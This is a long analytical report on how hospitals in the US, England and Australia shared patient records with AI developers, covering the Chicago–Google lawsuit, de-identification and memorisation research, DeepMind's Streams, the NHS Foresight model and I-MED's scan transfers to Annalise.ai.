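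Morgan Lewis also credited the university with "adequate precautions", which goes further than the ruling. A dismissal for lack of standing means that a federal court cannot hear the claim, not that the university complied with HIPAA. The case ended before either side presented evidence, so no court established whether an expert had assessed the data, how much identifying text remained in the notes, or whether the licence turned a research transfer into an unlawful sale.

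Under the ruling, someone like Dinerstein would probably need to know that Google had identified him to show injury from re-identification, and Google is the party most likely to have that information. Dinerstein had argued that he needed discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, to find out whether the university had met HIPAA's conditions. HHS could investigate a transfer without waiting for an injured patient, but an individual cannot force it to.

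### How someone could re-identify a record

A hypothetical dataset illustrates Dinerstein's worry about dates. Suppose it covers 300,000 patients, 1,000 of whom visit the hospital on any given day. Someone who knows one date on which Ellen Marsh visited can narrow her down to 1,000 people. If patients' visits are independent of each other, only about three of the others will share a second date with her, and there is about a 1 in 100 chance that any of them shares a third. Real visits cluster because clinics run on fixed days, so more patients would share her dates than this calculation suggests, but a few exact dates can still make someone much easier to identify.

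Researchers have long known about this kind of matching. In the 2000s Narayanan and Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public ones on IMDb. Palacios and colleagues recount a later medical example, in which a researcher compared news reports with discharge data from Washington State. The data listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses, and the researcher uniquely matched 35 of 81 patients named in the news to their records. The press had already written about these people, so the 43 per cent match rate is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary patient.

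Such attacks used to take expertise and a lot of manual work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes that effort as a practical limit on attacks, which AI agents can reduce by extracting clues, retrieving public evidence and reasoning across scattered traces. *AgentDoxx* (2026) adds that researchers had tested AI-based defences only against models working alone, so it was unclear whether the defences would work against a model that can search the web. It also cites work by Ko and colleagues in which identities emerged during ordinary analysis, without any instruction to look for them. These papers give good reason to think that attacks are getting easier, but they are not specifically about hospital records and don't establish how often an attack on a hospital's data would succeed.

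#### Doctors' notes

Free text is the hardest part of a record to de-identify. Hospitals have too many notes for people to redact by hand, and software that works in one place can fail in another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one trained model that found only 39 per cent of the names in a collection of nursing notes from elsewhere, while dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent.

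Palacios and colleagues tested newer tools on 100 notes about 96 patients from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The best language model overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96 per cent of them, leaving 211, or about two per note. Two purpose-built systems removed 76 and 80 per cent. The weaker of the two normally also uses a list of each patient's known details, but the researchers turned this feature off to make the comparison even.

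Many of the missed identifiers were local shorthand. A model given only HIPAA's list has no basis for recognising "TCH" as the hospital's abbreviation or a four-digit number as a staff member's pager. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, Claude's misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13, but it also removed more medical content that it should have kept.

The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert examined 49 of them and confirmed that all were real identifiers. A tool's published accuracy can therefore be too high, because an identifier that both the tool and the annotators miss is not counted as an error.

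The study covers one hospital, and missing an identifier does not mean that a patient has been re-identified. "TCH" by itself reveals only where a child was treated. But if the child has a rare cancer, the hospital, the diagnosis and a date may be enough to identify the family.

#### Scans

Removing the text around a scan doesn't change the image, which can also identify the patient. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) explains that software can rebuild a patient's face from an MRI or CT scan of the head. HIPAA treats full-face photographs and comparable images as identifiers. Some research databases therefore require contributors to "deface" brain scans by removing everything except the brain or by masking the face.

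Simkó (2026) argues in *MirrorNet* that the problem goes beyond faces. Simkó trained a pair of linked neural networks to translate between a cross-sectional medical scan and an identifying, non-medical image of the patient. From a scan not used in training, the system produced what Simkó calls a recognisable likeness, with an average error of 0.163 in the part of the image that shows identity. That error measures how closely the generated image matches the real one. A hospital would need to know what share of patients someone could identify from such images, which the error does not measure.

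Simkó concludes that the law should treat scans as biometric data, like fingerprints. This seems premature after one experiment. But if other groups reproduce the result, the chest scans in our hospital's archive could remain identifiable even after staff removed everything else on the Safe Harbor list.

### Whether a model can reproduce its training records

A company might keep the records secure and still reveal them through a model it trained on them. A model that generates the rest of a patient's history could, in principle, reproduce what really happened to that person. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) says that even how to define memorisation is an open problem for models trained on structured health records. It notes that basic probes were ineffective in an earlier attempt to extract identifiers from a language model trained on medical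 text, though more advanced attacks might work.

A good model should guess right fairly often, even about patients whose records it has not memorised. If it predicts that a diabetic patient will receive insulin, it may simply have learned ordinary medicine. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, addressed this problem by comparing patients whose records were used to train a model with patients whose records were held back. They trained the model on the histories of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset widely used in research. Each history was a sequence of codes for events such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, and the model learned to predict the next code.

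In one test, the researchers gave the model part of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100 codes. They did this for 3,000 patients from the training data and 3,000 others. With long extracts, the fully trained model did better on patients from the training data, but only by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

Another test checked whether the model could be used to extract a sensitive diagnosis. The researchers took 300 training patients and 300 others, all diagnosed with depression, and gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish that person from everyone in the training data. The model then generated 20 continuations per patient. Its best version produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4 per cent of continuations for the training patients and 16.8 per cent for the others, so knowing the start of someone's history was not enough to extract their diagnosis.

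In the most sensitive test, the team added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history, so that medical knowledge could not help predict it. They then trained a separate model on these histories. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score for recovering the labels of training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549, while its score for other patients stayed at chance. The model had therefore memorised something, though very little about most patients. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, and it scored 1.

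Stibbe and colleagues found no reliable way to extract an individual's record with these attacks, which is reassuring about this type of model. But their main model had 49.5 million internal settings, while some of the language models in the Texas test have hundreds of billions. Unlike Chicago's data, the histories contained no free-text notes or original timestamps. The researchers warn that an average can hide leaks that affect only a few patients. The overtrained model also shows that a developer with a small dataset can get a much worse result, which matters for rare diseases.

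Audits like this would be a sensible condition for sharing a model, but HIPAA's de-identification rules don't require them. Stibbe and colleagues want versions that work on existing models without retraining. European regulators ask whether a model can be personal data, but under the Chicago agreement the trained model was simply a product that Google licensed to the university.

### The argument that the risk is small

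The appeals court's reasoning contains a serious reply to all these experiments, which researchers carried out to see what was possible. A real attacker would also have to get hold of the data, know something else about the patient and have a reason to identify them. Google had promised not to identify anyone, and breaking that promise would have exposed it to legal action and a scandal. During four years of litigation, Dinerstein never claimed that Google had identified anyone.

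Hospitals can also make an attack harder by restricting access to the data. Clayton and colleagues describe access to four datasets from Bridge2AI, an NIH programme to produce data for AI research. One, CHoRUS, combines clinical records from 14 healthcare centres. The records are de-identified as far as practicable and kept in a secure data environment, and researchers cannot download them. Those responsible judged that the project posed minimal risk and needed no consent. Users of another dataset, on diabetes, must register, and the files they download for diabetes research are watermarked. A data access committee reviews requests to use the data for anything else.

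Federated learning is one way to avoid moving the records. Each hospital trains a model on its own computers and shares only the model's settings or summary statistics. The resulting model may be less accurate if patients differ a lot between hospitals, although researchers have developed ways to reduce this problem.

These controls deserve more weight than the claim that attacks are rare. A company that matched records to names would have no reason to announce it, and the patients would have no way to notice, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Blocking downloads protects patients even if a user has bad intentions. The University of Chicago relied more heavily on a contract. It could demand that Google return or destroy the records, but it had to trust Google's account of what happened to them in the meantime.

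In his complaint, Dinerstein also objected that the university had traded his record to a company for something of value. A secure data environment could make that trade safer, but someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

### Uploads and recordings in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved more basic failures than these attacks. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and health system in New York, announced on 5 November that people it did not name had entered patients' information into AI tools during radiology research. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that they did so without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. Weill Cornell had learned of it on 6 September.

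The information included medical record numbers, the accession numbers that a radiology department uses to find a scan, dates and times of service, the names of facilities and clinicians, diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not include patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers or Social Security numbers. Someone who saw no patients' names in such a file could easily assume that it was de-identified.

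Under HIPAA the data was not de-identified, because medical record numbers and exact dates are both on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. Even a limited data set cannot contain record numbers. Anyone with access to the hospital's system can type in a number such as Ellen Marsh's 4471902 and see her name, though the number would mean nothing to a stranger. Stempniak reports that Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access or misuse.

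Approval by an ethics board does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the board reviews a study's plan and usually isn't present when someone uploads a file. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, disclosed that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May during a study that its board had approved. The file may have contained a medical record number, a date of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. Loma Linda asked the platform to delete it.

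Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio chose to use software from Abridge, which records conversations between clinicians and families and turns them into notes. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit accuse the hospital of letting Abridge send recordings to its own servers and use them to improve its products. They allege that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this and in some cases left out the details about training AI.

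The parent who first filed the suit has two children who received care at the hospital, including mental health services. The parent claims that nobody told the family the software was running. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the hospital from using the software and to award damages. Van Alstin says the case has class-action status. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology.

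If the recordings did go to Abridge, much could depend on the contract. Transcribing a visit is a service to the hospital, which a business associate can perform with identifiable information. Improving a product that the company sells to other hospitals is harder to describe as a service to the hospital. The contract might allow Abridge to de-identify the recordings and then use them freely, but they could be hard to de-identify, because voice prints are on HIPAA's list of identifiers and a child talking to a therapist may mention relatives, a school or a street. An ethics board would not normally see any of this, because both the hospital and the vendor can treat the software as part of ordinary care.

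## National Health Service records in England: DeepMind and Foresight

Hospitals in England have also treated work with a technology company as part of ordinary care. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, began sending DeepMind, Google's AI company, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. Eight years later the National Health Service (NHS) gave university researchers pseudonymised records of about 57 million people for a project called Foresight, which used them to train a model. England has more committees that can examine such projects than the United States does. But each covers only some projects, and an organisation can avoid most of them by calling its work care or by relying on an earlier approval.

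### The English rules on research and confidentiality

A research ethics committee must review research that recruits NHS patients and research that uses identifiable records without consent. It does not have to review a study that uses only records from past care if the research team cannot identify the patients. Clinical audit and service evaluation, in which the NHS measures its own work, also fall outside its remit. An English hospital could therefore train a model on coded chest scans without ethics review, much as an American one could.

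Practice varies between AI projects. *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022) used routine NHS records with approval from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research in England. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used a dataset of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers report approval from a Data Access and Asset Group after an assessment of data protection risks. They worked in a secure data environment and used medical codes, without doctors' free-text notes.

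The line between research and service evaluation causes as much trouble in England as the line between research and quality improvement does in the United States. NHS England runs the health service and holds its national databases, and a committee called the Advisory Group for Data advises it on who may use them. The group's minutes of 5 June 2025 record that one applicant for data on heart valve operations had not sought ethics review because the work was service evaluation (NHS England, 2025). The group advised the applicant to seek review if the work turned out to be research. The minutes of the next meeting, a week later, describe a government application that kept referring to research while stating that the data were "exclusively for non-research purposes" (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025).

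English common law separately protects medical confidentiality. A doctor who learns something in confidence may pass it on only with consent, with legal authority or for a strong public interest. For direct care, doctors rely on implied consent. If a GP, or family doctor, sends a woman with a cough for a chest scan, she expects the radiologist to read the referral letter. Implied consent does not cover research, and she has no reason to expect that a software company will read the letter.

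Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows researchers to use confidential records without consent if asking patients is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. The HRA decides whether to allow this, on the advice of its Confidentiality Advisory Group, and a research ethics committee must also approve the study. The Oxford Vascular Study used this route. NHS England (2025) notes in the minutes of 15 May that, according to the study's privacy notice, people who joined before June 2020 had not been told about the linking of their records, and it was not feasible to ask for their consent again. The advisory group noticed that the study's application said researchers had asked them again.

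Regulations under section 251 also cover infectious disease. Public Health England used them during the pandemic to collect hospital records without patients' explicit permission, according to *Trends in risks of severe events and lengths of stay* (2021).

Since 2018 patients have been able to register a national opt-out from the use of their confidential information for research and planning. About 5.5 per cent have opted out, according to *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026) by medConfidential, which campaigns on the use of NHS records. The opt-out does not normally apply to data that NHS England considers de-identified, so a research dataset can still include data about someone who has opted out. Patients can hand in a separate form at their GP practice to stop their GP record from leaving the practice for purposes other than care.

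The Advisory Group for Data only advises. In January 2024 it deferred one application for lack of information, and the application then went ahead without returning to the group. NHS England told the group in May 2025 that it had since changed the process. Under NHS England's published procedure, a Profession Advisory Group also reviews requests that involve GP data. Its members come from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), along with NHS England's confidentiality lead.

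### The Royal Free's transfer to DeepMind

DeepMind built an app called Streams to warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects people in hospital for something else. Streams used a fixed formula that the NHS already used nationally, rather than a trained model. The formula compares a patient's latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product, with earlier results, and raises an alert if the ratio is 1.5 or above. If the usual level is 80 and today's is 130, the ratio is about 1.6, so the formula raises an alert. DeepMind later trained a model to predict kidney injury, but did so using de-identified records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

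The formula needs old blood tests, so the Royal Free had a reason to share some medical history. But many of the 1.6 million people whose records it shared would never need a kidney alert, and the records included information unrelated to kidneys. The public learned the scale of the transfer in 2016, when *New Scientist* obtained the agreement between the trust and the company.

The trust and DeepMind replied that Streams was for direct care. If so, patients had given implied consent, and the trust needed neither section 251 approval nor ethics committee review. The argument had some merit, because hospitals routinely let suppliers of computer systems handle identifiable records, and telling a doctor that a patient's kidneys are failing is plainly care. But the trust handed over the records so that DeepMind could test the app, before any doctor was using it on patients. In February 2017 Fiona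 Caldicott, who advised the NHS on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, told the trust that testing an app was not direct care and that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The trust had not told patients enough about the transfer, and it had not shown that a test needed 1.6 million records. The ICO held the trust responsible because the trust controlled the data and DeepMind was acting for it. The trust had to commit to finding a proper legal basis for any future tests and to commissioning an audit. The ICO did not fine the trust, and doctors at the Royal Free went on using Streams. The ICO did some of the work of an ethics committee, but its ruling came almost two years after the transfer began.

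Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records were transferred, claiming misuse of private information. English law allows one person to sue for a group only if all its members have the same interest in the claim, so Prismall had to rely on facts that were true of all 1.6 million people. Some had records containing almost nothing sensitive, and others might have talked publicly about their treatment. The High Court concluded that a claim based only on what they all had in common could not succeed, and it dismissed the case in May 2023. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. As with the Chicago lawsuit, the judges never had to decide whether the transfer was lawful.

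DeepMind took a different approach with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In 2016 the two announced a plan to train a model on about a million old eye scans. They obtained approval for the work as research, and Moorfields removed patients' identifiers before sharing the scans. Nobody asked the patients for consent. Two years later the team reported that its model matched leading specialists at deciding how urgently patients needed treatment.

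The project that used de-identified scans went through research review, while the one that used identifiable records of 1.6 million people did not. This is the reverse of what one would want if review is meant to protect patients' privacy, but it follows from the rules, under which the need for review depends first on whether the work is research.

### What Foresight is and how it works

The first version of Foresight used the records of 1.5 million patients of King's College Hospital, according to *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the project's researchers (Ellershaw, 2025). The team also used a mental health database from the South London and Maudsley trust. According to *Foresight* (2022), an ethics committee had approved that database for secondary use, patients could opt out of it, and an oversight committee controlled access.

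The trust's arrangement allows for different levels of risk. For a later tool, described in *Developing clinical informatics to support direct care and population health management* (2025), one oversight committee approved design work on de-identified data and another approved the use of identifiable data in the prototype.

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London worked on the national version of Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment. Foresight learned to predict the next code in a patient's history, like the model that Stibbe and colleagues tested for memorisation. To estimate a risk, researchers can have it continue one patient's history many times. If 12 out of 100 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12 per cent.

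By current standards the model is small. Ellershaw gives it 243 million internal settings and a training time of four days on eight processors. The dataset is the unusual part. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, from a number of people close to the whole population of England. (Ellershaw's slides have about 8 billion.)

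There is a good scientific case for using so many records. A hospital may see only a handful of people with a rare disease, too few to train a model or check its errors. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, says the researchers planned to test the model in different ethnic groups and look for signs of bias. SACHRP, the US advisory committee, worried that nobody would do this kind of testing. Requiring consent would have weakened these tests, since some groups would have been less likely to reply.

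One of the sources was a national collection of GP records that the NHS set up in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. It holds the coded GP histories of everyone in England except those who had opted out at their practice. NHS England may use it only for purposes related to COVID-19. This limit appears in the advisory group's minutes for every request for the data.

### An approval from 2020 for a project in 2023

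Foresight did not need its own agreement with NHS England because it joined an existing programme. According to the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), doctors were concerned early in the pandemic about how COVID-19 and heart disease affected each other. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, based at HDR UK, led a programme that linked hospital, GP, death and COVID-19 test records to study the problem. The programme later widened to cover health conditions in general, as long as the research was about COVID-19.

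A research ethics committee in Newcastle approved the programme of studies in 2020, about three years before Foresight joined it. According to the consortium's published papers, the approval covers research without consent on the whole population's de-identified records in secure data environments. HDR UK's register entry gives 3 December 2023 as Foresight's start date and 22 December as the date of its latest approval. The field for other approval committees is blank.

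The programme's own board seems to have approved the AI project. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a submission to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential, quotes the centre's working rules. New proposals went to an Approvals and Oversight Board, which could approve them, attach conditions or reject them, and took about a month on average. The centre said in its publicity that members of the public helped to review the project. Someone outside the research team therefore looked at Foresight before it began, but the board was a weak substitute for an independent committee because it belonged to an organisation that exists to promote research on health data.

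An umbrella approval made sense in 2020, when a few weeks' wait for a committee could delay findings on who was dying and why. Even medConfidential accepts that the rules were reasonable in an emergency. Many of the programme's studies are also similar, so a committee that has approved one count of strokes before and after the pandemic learns little from reviewing the plan for another.

Foresight differed from a study that answers one question, such as a count of strokes, because it could estimate the risk of any outcome in its vocabulary, including outcomes that nobody had in mind when the ethics committee approved the programme. The finished model also raises questions such as who may use it later and whether it has memorised any records. Those questions alone would have made it reasonable to send the project back to the ethics committee.

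#### Whether it was COVID-19 research

The researchers argued that it was. They planned, according to Ellershaw, to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and during 2023, to capture the pandemic's direct and indirect effects. According to the register entry, health services had struggled to work out whom to vaccinate first because existing models could be used only for narrow questions. A general model might help in the next pandemic.

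Other parts of the same entry are harder to fit within the limit. It describes "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and suggests using it for virtual screening and simulated clinical trials. In an earlier funding call (BHF Data Science Centre, 2023), the centre had told applicants to align their projects with the programme's aims and the impact of COVID-19 on heart and circulatory diseases. NHS England's case study lists a plan to "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research", which shows that the team knew of the limit and hoped to move past it.

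Both descriptions of the project are true, since a general model can be tested on COVID-19. But a purpose limit is easy to satisfy if a team can train a general model and then choose a COVID-19 test for it. Before training began, someone independent should have decided whether that was acceptable.

### The doctors' objection

The universities announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) said that the model could transform patient care by showing where to intervene early. A week later, when the researchers had been working on the project for well over a year, NHS England described it to the Advisory Group for Data under "any other business". NHS England told the group that this use of data was "novel" and that staff were working on the data used and on how to govern such projects.

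According to Ellershaw, a joint BMA and RCGP committee on GP computer systems emailed NHS England on 29 May, asking it to refer itself to the ICO and to pause the project in the meantime. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

The doctors complained that nobody had told them about the project, but they did not allege that anyone had leaked a record. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, said in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. They were unsure whether anyone had followed the proper process. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs are the data controllers for their patients' records, which makes GPs legally answerable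 for those records. She wanted to be sure that nobody was using the records beyond their intended scope.

NHS England depends on GPs to supply the data. If GPs come to think that limits on its use will not be respected, they have less reason to cooperate in the next emergency.

### NHS England's defence and medConfidential's accusations

NHS England defended the project to Digital Health News, saying that the researchers worked under a data sharing agreement that the GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed. Only approved researchers could use the secure data environment, and NHS staff had to check that material would not identify a patient before it could leave. According to the case study, the companies supplying computing power, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, could not see the data, the model or its outputs.

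medConfidential, in its submission of July 2025, accused both NHS England and HDR UK of breaking their own rules. In its view HDR UK had stretched an emergency permission to cover almost anything, and NHS England had let it happen. The advisory group's minutes support parts of each account.

| Claim | Made by | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| The GP advisory group reviewed the agreement | NHS England | It did, in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight started |
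| Foresight did not go to the Advisory Group for Data for approval | medConfidential | The group received updates on the project in May and June 2025, with no request for advice on whether to approve it |
| Once the group saw HDR UK's other new projects, it did not support the majority | medConfidential | It supported four of the eight |
| NHS England ended HDR UK's approval route because of questions about Foresight | medConfidential | NHS England had already barred new projects under the agreement by 5 June. The minutes give no reason |

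NHS England's statement about the GP advisory group was accurate but left out the dates. Doctors who reviewed an agreement in 2020 and 2021 could not have assessed a model first proposed in 2023. Readers could easily have thought that the BMA and the RCGP were complaining about something they had agreed to.

medConfidential exaggerated too. Besides miscounting the projects, it later claimed that the model's supporters had hurriedly added the COVID-19 limit after the row began. Yet Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), a report from the day after the launch, already described the model as limited to COVID-19 research.

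#### The meeting of 12 June

NHS England brought the eight projects to the advisory group on 12 June 2025 for advice on whether to let them go ahead as the last ones under the agreement. Foresight was not among them, but the meeting gives the best indication of how independent advisers might have treated it.

For each project, the group asked whether COVID-19 was central enough to justify using the GP data. It supported studies of how the pandemic affected patients with an irregular heartbeat and of heart attack care for people with kidney disease. Most members opposed studies of emergency visits for dental problems and of drugs prescribed to stroke survivors. They also opposed a simulation of policies on aortic disease and a study of people in their last year of life, which they thought too broad.

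A model for all diseases would have had difficulty passing that test. But the group did support a project on stroke and dementia that included better models for predicting risk, as long as it concentrated on COVID-19, so it might have approved a narrower version of Foresight. In several cases two members disagreed with the majority, so the boundary was not obvious even after a day of discussion.

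The group also asked whether any of the eight projects used AI, which suggests that the papers it received did not make this clear. It advised the programme's data controllers to make sure they knew how people would use the models' outputs after a project ended, and to consider any commercial aspects. It warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, so other researchers could have trouble repeating the work.

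The group complained that the documents for all eight projects did not specify which datasets the researchers would use. Foresight's register entry lists 29 datasets that the project accessed in England, while Ellershaw's slides mention eight. The two sources may group the data differently, but here too an outsider cannot tell how many of the 29 the model needed. medConfidential claims that every project had access to all the programme's data. If so, Foresight's board had little reason to ask which datasets the model needed.

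The advisory group also has weaknesses. Its rules require a majority of independent members, but on 12 June it had three independent members and three from NHS England. Others selected the documents it saw, which the minutes call a "curated set of documentation". The group also depended on NHS England to accept its advice.

#### Whether the data were personal

HDR UK described the training data as having had personal information "stripped away". According to medConfidential, this meant the data had been pseudonymised, with NHS England replacing names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code and leaving the rest. Exact dates remained, as in the Chicago records. As an example, the campaigners said that someone who knew the dates on which a woman had her three children could find her and read every other diagnosis linked to the same code. Foresight's data span only about five years,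 so few women would have three births in them, but those few would be easier to identify.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said that de-identifying such rich records was "notoriously challenging" and that models like this should stay under strict NHS control. Foresight did stay under NHS control, and even medConfidential, which has little trust in NHS England, understood in July 2025 that the model was still in a locked folder inside the secure data environment.

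The best part of NHS England's defence is that the researchers came to the data, so NHS England could stop the work at once when the doctors objected. The University of Chicago, by contrast, sent its records to Google and had to rely on a contract to protect them. But some patients who opt out do not want researchers to use their records at all, however safely. According to medConfidential, the national opt-out did not apply to Foresight's data because NHS England had switched it off for pandemic purposes. The group accepts that this was legitimate for real pandemic research. So whether these patients' opt-outs should have counted also depended on whether Foresight qualified as COVID-19 research.

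### What happened to the investigation

Little public information is available about the project after the summer of 2025. NHS England's representative gave the advisory group another update on 7 August, but verbally and in a confidential session, according to the minutes (NHS England, 2025). The project was still on hold a year later.

The most detailed account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, which had opposed the project from the start. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, which attacks a later study with some of the same leadership, the group writes that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access to the data. The ICO accepted this and found that NHS England was the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed. The group also says that NHS England relied on HDR UK's assurance that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, and that the ICO relied on NHS England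 on this point. Elsewhere on the same page, however, the group says the ICO found that HDR UK did not follow NHS England's rules. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential adds that the investigation report does not seem to be public.

If that account is right, the ICO settled who was responsible without anyone independently testing the claim about purpose. Even the answer on responsibility is odd, because the minutes of 12 June list sixteen universities as the programme's data controllers, including both of Foresight's, but not NHS England or HDR UK. The board that approved the project belonged to HDR UK. A patient would have had trouble finding out whom to complain to.

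The researchers published a preprint about the model in August 2026. In the passages that medConfidential quotes, they say that by the time of the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset. They had produced predictions and some early performance figures, but had not yet asked NHS England to check and release them. NHS England's case study had claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although no outsider had seen a checked result that could support this.

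medConfidential takes the preprint as proof that HDR UK misled the ICO. It points out that readers who want the data are told to contact HDR UK's centre, and that Cathie Sudlow, who led the centre, "coordinated approvals" for access. Neither detail proves much, since an administrator can coordinate approvals that someone else gives. The working rules are better evidence, because under them the centre's board decided whether each project could go ahead. The group also asks why HDR UK never took Foresight to the Advisory Group for Data after the pause, as it had done with the eight other projects. medConfidential reports that those projects went back to the group in revised form, and that the group then asked NHS England to check any later changes against the COVID-19 rules. The same process was open to Foresight.

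Foresight is not the only project that joined the programme this way. The eight projects in the June minutes have codes as high as CCU110, and medConfidential counts more than 100 that the programme's own board approved. Many were probably ordinary COVID-19 studies. The group understood that NHS England would check all projects using the pandemic GP data, but by July 2025 it had seen no sign of an investigation into the others.

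### Pandemic GP records after the pandemic

Researchers had wanted wider access to these GP records for some time. OpenSAFELY (2025), which provides a platform for analysing them, noted at an oversight meeting in June that interest in COVID-19 research was falling and that its users were keen for NHS England to finish the permissions for other work. NHS England had already approved that expansion and written to GP practices about it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. By telling GPs about the new purpose first, the NHS was much more open than it had been with Foresight, which GPs learned about from the publicity.

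By March 2026, Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, had signed a Direction (a formal order to NHS England) allowing the pandemic GP data to go to UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million volunteers. Foresight's 57 million patients were not asked for permission to use their records, but the UK Biobank volunteers had agreed when they joined that it could follow their health through their medical records, so there is a fair argument that the Direction carries out their wishes.

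medConfidential objects that the NHS collected the records under a promise to use them only for the pandemic. GPs had put the promise on their practices' websites in 2020. The group says that the government told practices no action was needed when the rules changed, so many sites would still display it.

Days after medConfidential published that criticism, the *Guardian* reported that UK Biobank's users had repeatedly posted volunteers' hospital data on the open internet. According to the campaigners, the newspaper was able to re-identify people from the data. They say UK Biobank defended itself by arguing that a stranger who knew nothing about a volunteer would find this difficult. That defence does not address the risk from a former partner or employer who knows the date of a volunteer's operation.

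The Direction covers only "consented cohorts", meaning groups of people who have agreed to take part in research, so it would not have authorised Foresight. medConfidential says officials are discussing a second stage for people who have not agreed, which could let a project like Foresight use GP records for work unrelated to COVID-19.

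## Radiology scans in Australia: I-MED and Harrison.ai

Moorfields obtained research approval before it shared about a million de-identified eye scans with DeepMind. In Australia, the private radiology chain I-MED shared millions of imaging studies with an AI company, and no public document shows that an ethics board approved the transfer before it began. The privacy regulator looked into the arrangement and took no action because it concluded the scans no longer counted as personal information.

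### The partnership and what patients knew

I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics and more than six million procedures a year. In 2019 it partnered with Harrison.ai, a Sydney start-up, and the two formed a joint venture called Annalise.ai to build software that reads scans. Harrison.ai now owns all of Annalise.ai.

The best account of what followed is the *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025 by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator. It states that I-MED gave Annalise.ai "less than 30 million" patient studies between April 2020 and January 2022, along with a similar number of radiologists' reports. A study is one complete imaging session and may contain several images. The studies included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. If the true figure was close to 30 million, it equalled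 nearly five years of I-MED's work, so many of the scans must have been made before the joint venture began.

I-MED did not notify these patients or ask for their consent, although a press release announcing the venture had said it would train its software on "millions of labelled anonymised imaging data". According to the University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*, I-MED's privacy policy also mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", but only 20 per cent of Australians read and understand privacy policies. A patient who did read that phrase would probably have thought of a university, not a company that the clinic partly owned.

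The news site Crikey reported the arrangement on 19 September 2024. Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup’s AI* put the number of scans transferred in the hundreds of thousands. The OAIC's much higher upper limit became public only the following year. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, raised concerns, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*, and some angry patients reportedly avoided I-MED's clinics.

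By then Annalise.ai's chest X-ray software had been on Australia's register of medical devices for four years. The device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, briefed the health minister on the affair in November 2024. In the brief, which it later released as *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the regulator said that device law had no requirements on how developers source or share data, and that these matters fell under clinical practice and privacy law.

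### What the privacy regulator examined

The OAIC began preliminary inquiries the day after Crikey's report and finished them on 7 April 2025. The privacy commissioner uses such inquiries to decide whether to open an investigation. They mainly concerned a rule that an organisation may use personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, unless the person consents or an exception applies. I-MED replied that the rule did not apply because it had removed enough detail that the data was no longer personal.

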